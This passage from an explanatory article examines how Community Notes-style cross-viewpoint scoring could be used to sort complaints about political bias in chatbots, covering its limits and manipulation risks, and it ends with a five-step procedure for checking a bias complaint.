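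| Complaint's score | Complaint's viewpoint | Probable meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near zero | People in both camps see the fault | Check the answer and correct it |
| Low | Far from zero | Mainly one camp sees the fault | Test how the chatbot treats the other side |
| Low | Near zero | Few people in either camp see the fault | Check any factual claim, then set it aside |

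Chatbot complaints would be harder to rate this way because the conversations are private, whereas thousands of contributors may see the same post on X. The developer would have to get users' permission, remove personal details, and set up a regular panel whose members rate enough of the same complaints for the model to estimate their viewpoints. At ten ratings each, the 5,250 complaints in the earlier example would require 52,500 ratings.

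Grouping complaints about the same fault would reduce the work. Arora and colleagues similarly used AI to match existing notes from X to posts on Bluesky, another social network. They checked 186 matches and found that 73% were right. In some of the wrong matches, the note and the post were about related subjects but not the same claim, so a developer would need people to check the groups. Delay would matter less than on X, because a chatbot can repeat the same fault for months, while a viral post does most of its damage in a day.

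The AI note writers are a live test of cross-viewpoint scoring on AI-written text, though they write short corrections rather than chatbot answers. In a field test that Arora and colleagues describe, raters who had judged both AI-written and human-written notes gave the AI-written ones higher helpfulness scores. SpaceXAI has also trained a version of Grok on data about which notes people found helpful, and uses another version to predict whether a draft will win enough support for publication. The second version has a role similar to a reward model's, but its target is agreement between people who usually disagree. Even with this filter, only about one in ten posts for which the system submitted notes ended up with a published one, partly because some posts attracted too few raters.

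X also tried a version of this approach on ordinary posts in a 2025 pilot, in which contributors rated posts to help X develop an algorithm for finding ones that people with different perspectives like. Social Media Today reported that the ratings did not affect how widely X showed a post. Stray and colleagues' survey is more relevant to chatbots because it measured both sides' approval of AI answers, but it did not sort complaints.

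### What agreement misses

Political opponents can agree on something false. Suppose most people in both parties believe that foreign aid takes up a quarter of the federal budget, and a chatbot correctly says that it is about 1%. A complaint about this answer could get a high score from both camps. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the algorithm has no independent measure of a note's quality to check its scores against. The accuracy of the COVID notes is reassuring, but their writers could cite medical research. Many complaints about political answers concern emphasis or fairness, and there may be no comparable source for judging those.

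The opposite error is probably more common in politics, because either camp can block a correct note by refusing to support it. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) cites evidence that contributors disproportionately flag the other side's posts and find their own side's notes more helpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025) that the system therefore does too little about the most divisive posts. A developer who acted only on high-scoring complaints could likewise leave a real slant in place because the side it favours saw nothing wrong. This wouldn't always happen, since Democrats in Westwood and colleagues' survey recognised a pro-Democratic slant in many answers.

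A single line of viewpoints may also be too simple. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second line, the model's error in predicting held-out ratings fell by 6%, while a third line barely reduced it further. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also divided them little along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most along it.

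Goyal and colleagues are more sceptical of extra dimensions. A single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and a typical contributor has rated fewer than 1% of notes, so a more complex model could fit noise rather than a real pattern. That worry is reasonable, but noise should not improve predictions of unseen ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos found no improvement when they shuffled the ratings at random. A complaint about a chatbot's vaccine advice might divide people who trust health agencies from people who don't, with Democrats and Republicans in both groups. Adding a second dimension would reveal that division but not whether the complaint was right.

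A rating system can miss small groups' complaints entirely. Only 1,921 of the 2.3 million notes were in Greek script, and they received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of them. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the rate was 11.7%, about the same as for notes in general, so the main problem was a shortage of raters. Complaints about a chatbot would face the same shortage. If a chatbot misdescribed a Native American tribe's treaty rights, few raters in either party would know enough to object.

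People can also manipulate the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that the channel's owner had posted on X. It was rated helpful within about three hours but lost that status roughly a day later. The article doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but it reports at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

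The algorithm is particularly vulnerable to such campaigns because it places new contributors near zero, the neutral point, until it has enough of their ratings. A partisan with a new account can therefore look neutral. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to contributors whose ratings have matched the quality of notes after adjusting for viewpoint. In their tests, this reduced the effect of simulated attacks and let the system reach the same accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings.

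### A procedure for checking complaints

Cross-viewpoint scores can help a developer decide which complaints to examine first, but the developer still has to examine the chatbot's answers. Suppose a Republican asks a chatbot for a speech in favour of voter ID laws and gets three lukewarm paragraphs, including a claim that no other democracy asks voters for identification. The user complains that the chatbot is biased. A developer could check the complaint in five steps.

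1. Separate factual errors from value disputes. Many democracies ask voters for identification, so the developer should correct that sentence whichever party benefits and however many people complained. Whether preventing fraud justifies making it harder for some people to vote is a value dispute, and counting complaints won't settle it.

2. Sample people who didn't complain, and answers that nobody complained about. If 15% of users see hostility, a random sample of about 550 from each party will measure this to within three percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the 15% in both parties from the 8.6% and 21.4% in the earlier example. Dividing the number of complaints by the estimated number of users who saw hostility then gives each party's reporting rate. The answers without complaints may contain slant that users missed.

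3. Hide the model's name. New raters from both parties should judge the speech alongside other answers, without knowing which chatbot wrote it or that anyone complained. If the developer also wants to measure the chatbot's reputation, it can show the name to a random half of the raters and compare the two halves.

4. Rerun the request with the sides swapped. This is a paired-prompt test built around a real complaint. The developer asks for a speech against voter ID laws in otherwise identical words, and repeats both requests perhaps ten times, because answers vary by chance. If the speeches against the laws are consistently more persuasive, the user has found a slant. If both sets are lukewarm, the chatbot writes dull speeches. The comparison works for value disputes but can mislead on factual questions, where one side may simply have better evidence.

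5. Report the results by party. The developer should give separate figures for Democrats, Republicans and independents, with the number of people in each group, and list factual errors separately. In the earlier example, the average share of users who saw hostility was 15% both before and after the adjustment, so an overall figure would have hidden the harm to B's supporters.
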